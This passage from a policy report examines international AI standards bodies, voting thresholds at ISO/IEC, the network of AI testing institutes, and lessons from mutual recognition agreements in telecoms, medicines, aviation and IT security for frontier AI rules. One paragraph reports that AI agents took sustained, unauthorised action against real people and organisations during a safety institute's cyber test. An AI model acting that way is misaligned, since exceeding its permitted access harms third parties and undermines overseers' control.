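ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though they may extend the deadline once by up to a year. That is slow for AI. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. Even if it doubled only every seven months, that capacity would grow about 35-fold in 36 months. A standard for keeping records could still be usable after that much growth, but a fixed set of test questions would be useless.

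### How many countries can block a text

To pass the enquiry stage, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. ISO says all its full members can vote at this stage, including those that took no part in the drafting.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 22 participating members when it presented its work in its early years. By December 2020, ISO listed 31, along with 16 observers. The committee may well have grown since, so the table also covers two larger memberships.

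| Participating members, all voting | Noes that block if nobody else votes | Noes that block even if many other countries vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 8 | 11 |
| 40 | 11 | 14 |
| 50 | 13 | 17 |

The first column of noes comes from the one-quarter test and the second from the two-thirds test. Outside votes can also help block a draft. If all 31 members and 16 observers voted, any 12 noes would block it.

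Each rival coalition has more members than it would need to block a draft. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, although one of them, the EU, has no vote in ISO. China's organisation, WAICO, started with 29 signatories in July 2026 and had 38 founding members by November. But signing a declaration does not put a country on SC 42. If about a dozen members of each coalition took part and voted as a bloc, either coalition could block a draft. The 27 EU countries vote separately, so fewer than half of them could also block a draft if they were on the committee and voted together.

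A coalition could try to outvote the other members of a committee by signing up new members. If 20 allied countries joined a committee of 31, they would have 20 of the 51 votes, enough to block any draft but 14 short of the two-thirds needed to pass one. They would also have to give technical reasons for voting no, because ISO and IEC do not count a no vote that comes without technical comments.

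A draft rejected at this stage can still pass. In 2007, national bodies in SC 42's parent committee voted down DIS 29500, a draft standard for office documents. They met to discuss the comments and then had 30 days to change their votes. The draft passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, Quality Digest reported. A blocking minority can therefore force a discussion, but enough of its members must keep voting against the draft to stop it.

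### Who does the work

Americans hold the top posts in SC 42. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab will remain chair until the end of 2027. Diab was already chair in the committee's early years, as an American representative. Kerry found that representatives of EU countries held most secretariat positions across ISO and IEC in 2024.

These counts do not fit the claim that China dominates international standards. Kerry acknowledges that China's role has grown and that it has tried to steer standards towards its own interests, especially in 5G and 6G. But people who worked with Chinese participants told Kerry that those participants were often constructive, and that when China tried to game the process, weak proposals were mostly filtered out.

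The evidence, however, does not include figures for SC 42's experts and proposals by country. A secretariat has to be neutral, and experts write most of the text in working groups whose membership is hard for outsiders to see. Nobody can therefore rule out that China, or the United States, has much more influence over particular standards than its one vote gives it. Kerry recommends that standards bodies publish more about who takes part.

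Participants' employers matter as well as their countries. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the members of the American committee that contributes to SC 42. The committee also includes Nokia's American business, a Mitsubishi Electric laboratory and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute. Taiwan is not an ISO member, so the American committee gives a Taiwanese institution access to SC 42's work that its own government lacks.

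Taking part costs money, mostly for people's time. The procedures reproduced by Metanorma list national dues, travel and experts' hours as costs, and they encourage remote meetings. As a rough illustration, suppose an expert costs $150,000 a year and spends one day a week on a standard for three years. That comes to $90,000, and two trips a year at $4,000 each bring the total to $114,000. The expense would be negligible for Nvidia, but a small standards body might have to give up other work to afford it.

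### Europe, the ITU and the testing institutes

SC 42 is only one of several places where a country can take part:

| Body | Who takes part in decisions | Main product | Way in for a country without chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | International standards | Propose, draft and vote |
| JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | European standards, some with legal effect under the AI Act | Through a European standards body, or indirectly through SC 42 |
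| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Mainly governments | Voluntary technical standards | Join the relevant study group |
| Network of safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Guidance on evaluating models | Set up an institute, or work with an existing one |

Countries outside Europe can influence JTC 21's work through SC 42, because European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC standards, sometimes with changes. This influence is limited because the Commission can turn down an ISO/IEC standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission has a formal link to SC 42 that lets it nominate experts and comment on drafts but not vote.

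As a UN agency, the ITU is open to nearly every government. Its Study Group 21 works on AI benchmarks, and the agency's July 2026 summit included a workshop on them. The ITU also helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission that month. The commission's roughly 44 members include leaders from Rwanda, Togo and Kazakhstan, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Small countries rarely get such access to suppliers, but the commission does not write standards, and its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The ITU's wide membership may make the leading AI powers reluctant to give it authority over frontier models, just as the United States and the EU once kept internet governance away from it.

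The safety institutes have a much smaller group, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not among them, although OpenAI listed it among countries with institutes.

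Members share evaluation tools, methods and unsolved problems, and some have tested models together. In July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance on best practice. The British institute publishes much of this work and seems to do a good deal of the organising. It also wrote Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Kenya has no frontier developer, but its institute can help decide what counts as a good test before anyone proposes a formal standard. Countries outside the network can still work with individual members. Germany, which the EU represents in the network, signed its own joint statement with Britain in June.

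The American member, formerly CAISI, changed its name in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the new name. Tanner and colleagues still used the old name on 11 August, and the British institute was using the new one by 12 October. The change fits President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

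Technical documents already use the new vocabulary. CAISSI is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift", according to NIST. Uplift generally means how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, such as making a weapon. Foreign experts who want to comment will first have to work out whether "SI" covers the same systems as "AI" in their own rules. They may also wonder how neutral the centre is, since NIST (2026) listed shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI among its aims.

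### The price of inclusion

Slow work on standards can delay legal protections, as it did in Europe. The EU's AI standards ran late, and in 2026 it put off the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. That figure applies to standalone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whose deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies got more time to prepare, but job applicants will wait longer for the protections. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026.

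Wide participation was one cause of the delays, along with changes to the Act and slow national governments. Each additional participant can submit comments that the drafters have to answer, and CEN and CENELEC turned to a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

Leaving countries out has a cost too, because governments that had no say in a text have less reason to use it. There are several ways to limit the delay without excluding them:

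- **Observer status** lets a country read drafts and comment at little cost. In ISO, full members that only observe a committee can still vote at the enquiry stage, so they have more power than the label suggests.
- **Tiered membership** gives more say to countries that do more work. ISO's version causes little resentment because countries choose their own level. The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, which Washington assigned, caused a lot.
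- **Funded seats** pay for experts from poorer countries. At $114,000 each, 1% of the planned $250 million Pax Silica Fund would pay for 21. An independent secretariat should choose them, or they may feel obliged to agree with whoever pays.
- **A small drafting group with wider ratification** is the fastest option. Its weakness is that everyone else sees the text late and can do little except accept or reject it.

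The last two would work well together for testing standards. A drafting group of about ten experts, a few of them in funded seats, could finish a method in months and send it to a larger group for comment and a vote. The group would need members from countries that buy AI as well as those that build it, since buyers have to rely on the results.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three options for how large the wider group should be: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI, the United States and other signatories together with China, or every country. The first group resembles today's network and would be the easiest to start with. It would be enough to agree on a common testing method, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would need at least the second group.

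### From best practice to a formal standard

Britain is trying to build standards up from what testers and companies already do. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the director of Britain's AI Security Institute said not to expect mature standards for current AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, is more ambitious. The institute plans to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not want to make these practices compulsory.

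The plan focuses on new risks, including those that arise while a company is still developing a model. The AI Security Institute has direct experience of these. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. The institute has since changed the security of its testing environment, so it will have to follow some of the practices it recommends.

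Britain has used a similar route before. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, explains that the government wrote a voluntary code for AI cybersecurity and intended it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, another European standards body. The trade association techUK objected that the code was not mature enough. Its members also complained that including requirements, which belong in a standard, undermined the work of Britain's national standards body. The institute can avoid a similar dispute by testing its practices with several developers first and involving the standards body early.

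The institute depends on those developers' goodwill because no law requires them to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that a partner country's influence on testing can depend on decisions in Washington.

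A formal standard would make that influence more secure, since Britain's vote in SC 42 does not depend on access to anyone's models. The institutes could also apply together for a "category C" liaison, which would let them help a working group draft standards but not vote or lead the project. A "category A" liaison could also propose standards, but the network would have to be a non-profit legal entity to qualify. Either application would need the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so the institutes would have to persuade countries that have no institute.

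## How mutual recognition works

Mutual recognition lets countries keep different rules without making companies repeat every test. Governments have tried it with telephones, medicines, aircraft and computer security. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counts more than 130 mutual recognition agreements and finds that governments rarely report how well they work. The few well-documented agreements therefore matter a good deal.

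### Three depths of recognition

Most mutual recognition agreements take the most limited form, in which a country keeps its own rules but accepts foreign test reports or certificates. For example, a laboratory in Munich tests a telephone against American rules, and the American regulator accepts the certificate without repeating the test. The regulator has to trust the laboratory but doesn't need to evaluate German law.

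A country can go further and accept another country's rules as equivalent to its own. The United States and the EU did this in 2004 for 49 types of marine equipment. Both already followed rules from the International Maritime Organization, so the agreement was fairly easy to reach. A manufacturer can now sell this equipment in both markets by following one set of requirements, which the U.S. Coast Guard describes as the agreement's purpose.

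In the deepest form of mutual recognition, each country accepts whatever is lawful in the other. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, anything a shop may legally sell in New Zealand may also be sold in Australia, and vice versa. The two countries assume that their rules are equivalent, except for listed exceptions such as road vehicles and gaming machines. A government that objects to a particular product can claim a temporary exemption. Ministers then decide whether a common standard is needed, and a two-thirds majority can impose one on all participating governments.

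The EU applies a similar principle among its members where it has no common rules, and the Commission and a court enforce it. Even there, Pelkmans finds in *Mutual Recognition in Goods and Services* that the principle alone contributed only modestly to the free movement of goods. Australia and New Zealand are also unusually close partners, with a preferential trade agreement dating from 1922, and few other pairs of countries would accept each other's laws so readily.

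### From a signed text to an accepted certificate

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) uses the shallowest form of mutual recognition, and many later agreements copied it. It has a general framework and six annexes, each covering one sector.

**Scope.** Each annex lists the products and laws it covers. The framework states that neither side is accepting the other's technical rules.

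**Designation.** Each government names authorities that choose the laboratories and certification bodies to serve as its assessors. When one side proposes an assessor, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it, and can ask for 30 more to check evidence against it. The assessor joins the list only after the other side confirms it.

For telecommunications, the authorities must choose assessors that comply with international guides on competence. Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through their own worldwide network, though it doesn't bind governments.

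The two sides then begin a confidence-building trial, which lasted 18 months for boats, 24 months for telecommunications and three years for medicines and medical devices. During the telecommunications trial, regulators evaluated foreign test reports themselves and had to answer the applicant within six weeks. Full recognition begins only if the trial succeeds.

Each side's authorities regularly audit their own assessors, and the two sides compare methods and can run joint audits. They also give each other 60 days' notice of changes to the law, except in emergencies.

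A government that doubts an assessor's competence explains why in writing, and the assessor can reply. A committee for the sector has 10 days to settle the matter. If it can't, a joint committee has another 10 days. If that committee can't agree either, the government that complained can have the assessor suspended. The assessor's earlier certificates normally stay valid, but a regulator can reject them on safety grounds.

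These rules favour the more cautious side, which can keep an assessor off the list or suspend one within about 20 days. Regulators can also withdraw a dangerous product at any time, provided they inform the other side within 15 days. Because a regulator can stop relying on foreign tests so quickly, it takes less risk by starting.

### What recognition saves

If every pair of countries signs its own agreement, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Ten countries need 45, and an eleventh would add ten more. One shared arrangement could cover all ten countries, and an eleventh would only have to join it.

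Mutual recognition agreements don't automatically extend to other countries. Under the 1998 text, the United States doesn't have to accept a third country's certificate just because the EU does. After leaving the EU, Britain needed its own marine equipment agreement with the United States (UK Government, 2024).

Mutual recognition saves companies money on tests. Suppose a test costs $2 million and a regulator's review of someone else's test costs $100,000. For a company selling in ten countries, testing costs $20 million if each country runs its own test. With recognition, one test ($2 million) and ten reviews ($1 million) cost $3 million.

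The calculation assumes that all ten countries accept the same test. If their rules differ, a company may still need ten tests, although one laboratory near its headquarters could run them all. Correia de Brito and colleagues find that differences between rules account for most of the cost of technical trade barriers, and the usual agreements do not remove these differences. Large exporters tend to have long-standing arrangements with foreign assessors, so newcomers and small companies may gain the most from recognition.

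### What one test can miss

Suppose a test misses a certain dangerous fault 20% of the time. Three independent tests with that same miss rate would all miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If three countries rely on a single test instead, they miss it 20% of the time, or 25 times as often.

Real tests are rarely independent. Laboratories may use the same method, train their staff at the same universities or rely on the same documents from the manufacturer. In a simple model, the three tests all succeed or fail together in a fraction *c* of cases and are independent in the rest. The chance that all three miss the fault is then 0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*).

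| Cases with shared blind spots (*c*) | All three tests miss the fault | One recognised test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

When countries' tests are nearly identical, the second and third add little safety, so little is lost by dropping them. Mutual recognition reduces safety the most when each country tests differently.

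The 0.8% figure also depends on countries sharing their results, so that one failed test keeps the product out of all three markets. If each country acts only on its own test, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them lets the faulty product in, though only a 0.8% chance that all three do. With one recognised test, there is a 20% chance that all three let it in, and otherwise none does. If the fault harms only local users, separate tests make it much less likely that users in all three countries are exposed at once. But if a product on sale in one country could do damage everywhere, a single test that binds all three countries is safer than three tests whose results aren't shared.

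Countries can recover much of the lost safety by requiring two tests from assessors that use different methods, without going back to separate national tests. If the two tests are independent, both miss the fault only 4% of the time. If all ten countries in the earlier example review both tests, the total cost rises from $3 million to $6 million, still less than a third of the original $20 million.

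### Choosing the easiest assessor

A company that can choose its assessor may look for a lenient one. Suppose three assessors miss a fault 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If companies chose at random, faulty products would pass about 23% of the time. A company that suspects a problem with its product will choose the third assessor and pass 40% of the time. The strict assessors lose customers, which gives them a reason to relax their own tests.

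A company can also try one assessor after another until one passes its product. Even if each of three independent assessors misses a fault only 20% of the time, the company has a 49% chance of getting the faulty product passed. Extra independent tests make products safer when a product has to pass all of them, but less safe when one pass is enough and failures stay secret. Assessors should therefore have to report failed tests to every participating regulator.

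Consumer groups raised a related objection to transatlantic agreements. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) warned that looser oversight makes it easier for industry to evade regulation, and opposed moving public duties to private bodies abroad. This concern is reasonable for commercial assessors, which depend on fees from the companies they assess, but it applies less to agreements in which government inspectors rely on each other's inspections.

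Aviation regulators do not let manufacturers choose who certifies a new design. Under rules published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the agency certifies new designs only from applicants in the United States, and the EU's regulator certifies them only from applicants in the EU. A manufacturer would have to move its design business across the Atlantic to change regulators.

### The EU-US agreement of 1998

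The agreement took four years to negotiate, and businesses hoped it would save them more than $1 billion. The table shows what happened to its six annexes.

| Annex | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In use from December 2000 | International standards and a global market |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | In use from December 2000 | Similar to telecommunications |
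| Recreational craft | In use from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the annex didn't cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in use | The American regulator would not rely on European assessors |
| Medicine factory inspections | Never fully in use until a new annex replaced it in 2017 | The two sides did not complete confidence-building |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | Confidence-building failed despite two extra years |

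Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 the agreement covered only about a fifth of the trade its negotiators had expected. The United States has a separate *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with the EEA EFTA states (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), which has annexes only for the three sectors that came into use under the first agreement.

Mutual recognition failed for electrical safety because the two systems differed and neither side trusted the other to follow the agreed procedure. In Europe, manufacturers could declare most electrical products safe themselves. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required approved laboratories to test the products first. Many of the laboratory applications that European governments sent to OSHA were incomplete or not in English. OSHA rejected some and insisted on visiting laboratories itself, although under the electrical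 safety annex it was supposed to rely on European authorities for site visits. It also started charging a fee.

The EU considered this a breach of the agreement, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* suspended the EU's obligations under the annex. The EU later asked OSHA to consider accepting manufacturers' declarations, but OSHA refused and kept its system of testing before sale, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*.

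The dispute nearly spread to telecommunications, because that annex could leave its trial period only after enough assessors had been accepted under the electrical safety annex. The joint committee changed the telecommunications trial terms, as USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* records, and the annex went ahead. Linking sectors is a bad idea in mutual recognition because a dispute in one can delay another, but trade negotiators like to do it because each side can then claim a fair exchange.

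The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reluctant from the beginning on medicines and medical devices. Its enforcement staff worried about loose wording during the negotiations, according to MD+DI, a trade publication. The FDA had to examine the laws and practices of the EU and each member country, and it complained that it had too little money to do so. But Canada evaluated all 15 countries in less time, so the number of countries was probably not the main obstacle. An FDA official said the agency had refused to compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance.

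### A second attempt with medicine factories

The new annex for medicines took effect on 1 November 2017. The EU had confirmed in June that the FDA could carry out inspections at an equivalent level, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). BioPharm International reported that the FDA assessed European authorities one at a time, and that the first eight were those of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

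This avoided much of the earlier trouble, since the FDA could start using reports from the authorities that had passed while it assessed the others. But the EU did not want its members permanently divided. According to PharmTech, the deal would end if the FDA did not finish assessing the rest by July 2019. The FDA has now approved the authorities of all 27 EU countries for human medicines and 18 for veterinary medicines, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. It has similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

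The two sides also limited what they recognised. Each regulator uses the other's reports on routine inspections to help decide whether a factory makes medicines of good quality. Neither side has to approve a medicine because the other did. Both can still inspect factories in the other's territory, though Pink Sheet's *EU, US Finally Agree On Mutual Recognition Of GMP Inspections* notes that this should be exceptional. The annex also provides for reassessments, so an authority that passed once may later lose its status.

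### Common Criteria and its cap

The Common Criteria are an international method for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Evaluations have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, evaluators examine the product more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure.

The participating countries share one arrangement instead of signing dozens of bilateral agreements. Some issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting country in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A small country can therefore benefit without paying for its own evaluation system, but it then depends entirely on other countries' evaluations.

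The original arrangement, from 2000, covered levels up to EAL4. Its 2014 replacement covers general certificates only up to EAL2, plus the developer's procedures for fixing flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The replacement also covers certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of security requirements for one type of product. Countries can still evaluate products at higher levels, but other participants don't have to accept the results.

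The cap probably exists because thorough evaluations are much harder to compare than simple ones. At higher levels, more depends on the evaluator's judgment, so two competent laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same product. A shared profile reduces that problem by specifying in advance what they should examine. The members accepted a lower limit on recognition to keep a large group together, which seems sensible for ordinary office equipment. A bank or an army that needs more assurance has to get it elsewhere, and participants may refuse a certificate at any level for systems that handle classified information.

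The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* lists two criticisms of the arrangement: it has no permanent staff to check that participants follow the rules, and little control over how companies make a product once they have the certificate.

### Aviation before and after the 737 MAX

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rely on each other far more than most regulators do. When one certifies a new design, the other validates that decision without starting again. A 2008 agreement helped bring their procedures closer together, and the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 2022 that the two systems were largely similar.

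As trust grew, EASA examined less and less of what the FAA had approved. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked the crashes to flawed flight-control software and poor oversight. EASA had validated the aircraft for service in Europe, which is consistent with the model of shared blind spots, in which a second regulator that depends on the first one's work is likely to miss what the first one missed.

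After regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, EASA examined it with Boeing and the FAA for more than 20 months. EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects. He also promised to examine aircraft from Canada and Brazil more closely, according to *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*, from Air Freight News.

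The agreement survived because EASA could check more without withdrawing from it. The FAA also became stricter and now treats changes to key flight controls as "major", according to the Star-Advertiser's *FAA, EASA to collaborate on new airplane certification*. The two agencies have since agreed to decide how much to rely on each other based on the risk involved, so they can concentrate on new or dangerous features and leave routine ones to the original regulator. Florian Guillermet, who now runs EASA, told Reuters reporters Hepher and Plucinska that the agencies were "working now as trustful partners".

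### Why some agreements lasted

The agreements that lasted mostly began with technical rules that were already similar. Telecommunications had international standards, ship equipment had the International Maritime Organization's rules, and aviation regulators had spent years aligning their procedures. The rules also have to remain similar after the agreement is signed. The recreational craft annex worked until Europe changed its requirements and nobody updated the annex to match.

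Regulators also had to want the agreement, because the presidents and trade ministers who could sign it couldn't make it work. In 2004 the European Commission decided against any further traditional agreements with the United States, noting that a political agreement could not guarantee results when an independent agency had to carry it out. The FDA's later cooperation on medicines supports this view. The agency had resisted a broad agreement, but it made a narrower one work once it could judge each partner separately.

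The more durable arrangements let a cautious regulator rely on its partners a little less without leaving the arrangement. EASA increased its own checks, the FDA kept the right to inspect, and the Common Criteria countries lowered the maximum assurance level they recognize. OSHA and the EU found no such compromise on electrical safety, and their annex was never used.

These few cases are nearly all among rich countries with long experience of working together, so they may make recognition look easier than it would be between rivals. Recognition also takes time. The medicines annex that worked came 19 years after the first attempt, and the shortest trial period in the 1998 agreement lasted 18 months, long enough for many AI test methods to go out of date.

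## Mutual recognition applied to national rules for advanced AI

Regulators of telephones and aircraft could rely on each other because their rules were already similar. Rules for advanced AI are similar mainly in the paperwork they require. Most governments that regulate frontier models want developers to write down how they manage severe risks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing such plans. Governments agree much less about who should test a model before release.

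### The rules in late 2026

The table compares seven sets of rules. The column on Congress is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) and, for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, on Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Australian column is based on EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Powers of ten are the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

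| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | US voluntary framework | Three bills in Congress | South Korea: AI Basic Act | China | Australia: announced law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Act in force; code voluntary | In force | Voluntary | Not law | In force | In force | No bill yet |
| **Who is covered** | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Models the government designates in secret | Developers of advanced models | Models of at least 10²⁶ that meet further criteria | Generative AI services for the public | Developers of the most advanced models |
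| **Testing** | Developer evaluates the model, including by attacking it | Developer assesses catastrophic risk by its own published method | Up to 30 days' access before release | Evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Developer assesses and reduces risks | Security assessment before launch, for services that can sway public opinion | Independent evaluation |
| **Documents** | Safety framework and model report | Published framework, plus a report on each new model | None published | FRONTIER (July): model cards and risk frameworks | Results go to the science ministry | Filing with the internet regulator | Published safety framework |
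| **Incident deadlines** | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None known | FRONTIER (July): "timely" reports | None fixed in the Act | 1 to 4 hours for major cyber incidents at most companies | Quick reports; no number yet |
| **Outside assessors** | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Optional; developer discloses their role | Six companies have promised to hire auditors | Private under MONITOR and FRONTIER, government under SAFE | Voluntary certification | Optional | Required |
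| **Could be recognised now** | Partly: foreign evaluators' reports | Partly: foreign tests and standards the developer uses | No | No | Partly: foreign test data | No | Not until there is a law |

"Partly" means that a regulator could take foreign work into account under its present rules. It would not have to accept the conclusion.

The thresholds alone cause mismatches. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations needs a safety framework in Europe but has no obligations in California or South Korea under these rules.

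China's rules are the hardest to match because they mostly address different risks. The national standard for the pre-launch assessment lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and developers check their model's answers to at least 2,000 questions. A European test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be of little use in that assessment, and the AI Office would learn little about that risk from a Chinese filing. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons and loss of control, so it would be a better place to look for common tests.

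US states have mostly copied each other's laws instead of recognising them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomes this "reverse federalism" and says that Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures. A developer that meets the Illinois rule would have an outside report, which SB 53 alone does not require, to show regulators in Brussels or Canberra.

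### Washington's framework and its auditors

The American framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues explain that the government designates "covered frontier models" in a classified process, and that the order states no purpose for early access beyond deciding whether a model is covered. Agencies had until 1 August to design the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get new models at home and abroad, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. A foreign regulator therefore cannot tell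 what a model has passed, or whether the government set a pass mark.

A separate White House accord may produce something easier to share. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September with four commitments and no dates. The dates came in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
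- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and it is unclear what their audits will cover. Auditors often check whether a company follows its own procedures rather than test what its models can do. A European official could use one of these auditors' reports if it contained test results, but a letter confirming that the company followed its procedures would be almost useless.

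The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for federal rules that would require building a network of private assessors from scratch. Good auditors may be hard to find by December 31. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

Of the bills in Congress, SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verification organisations. Another government would probably trust evaluations under SAFE more readily, because the evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to take effect, and the bill has only one Republican backer.

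### The legal openings

Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements. Under such an agreement, a qualifying assessor in Seoul or Toronto could certify a biometric system, such as facial recognition, for the European market. Article 39 doesn't affect providers of other standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, because they assess their own systems.

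Article 39 does little for frontier models, since notified bodies assess high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The code of practice is more useful for general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The code does not require these evaluators to be based in Europe. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can therefore receive British or Japanese test results as evidence today without a treaty, though it does not have to accept their findings.

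California's SB 53 allows a narrower form of recognition, which covers federal incident-reporting rules but not foreign laws. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules. A developer can then meet California's reporting requirement by following the federal one. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use international standards and outside assessors. A developer can therefore include a foreign test in its framework, but California gives the test no special weight.

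Australia has the most freedom because it hasn't drafted its law. The duties it has announced closely resemble those in the European code: a published safety framework, independent evaluation, security controls and incident reports. The new regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which already belongs to the network of testing institutes, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government could accept European model reports and require a supplement for local risks. It has given no date for introducing the bill.

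### One safety file for California and the EU

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the European code and wants to use one safety file to release the model in both places.

| Part of the file | California | EU, under the Act and code | Serves both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, reviewed every year | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Mostly |
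| Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Published summary | Detailed results in the model report | Yes |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Not required | Required | No |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses how far it used one | Expected, with exceptions | Yes |
| Risks from the company's own use of the model | Summary to the state, usually every three months | No matching quarterly summary | No |
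| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Not required by SB 53 | Required | No |
| Incident reports | Own definitions and deadlines | Own definitions and deadlines | Rarely |

The shared requirements include the expensive ones. The developer can run its weapons and hacking tests once, to the more detailed European specification, and write a public summary for California. It then adds a chapter on manipulation and a copyright policy for the EU, and sends the quarterly summaries to California.

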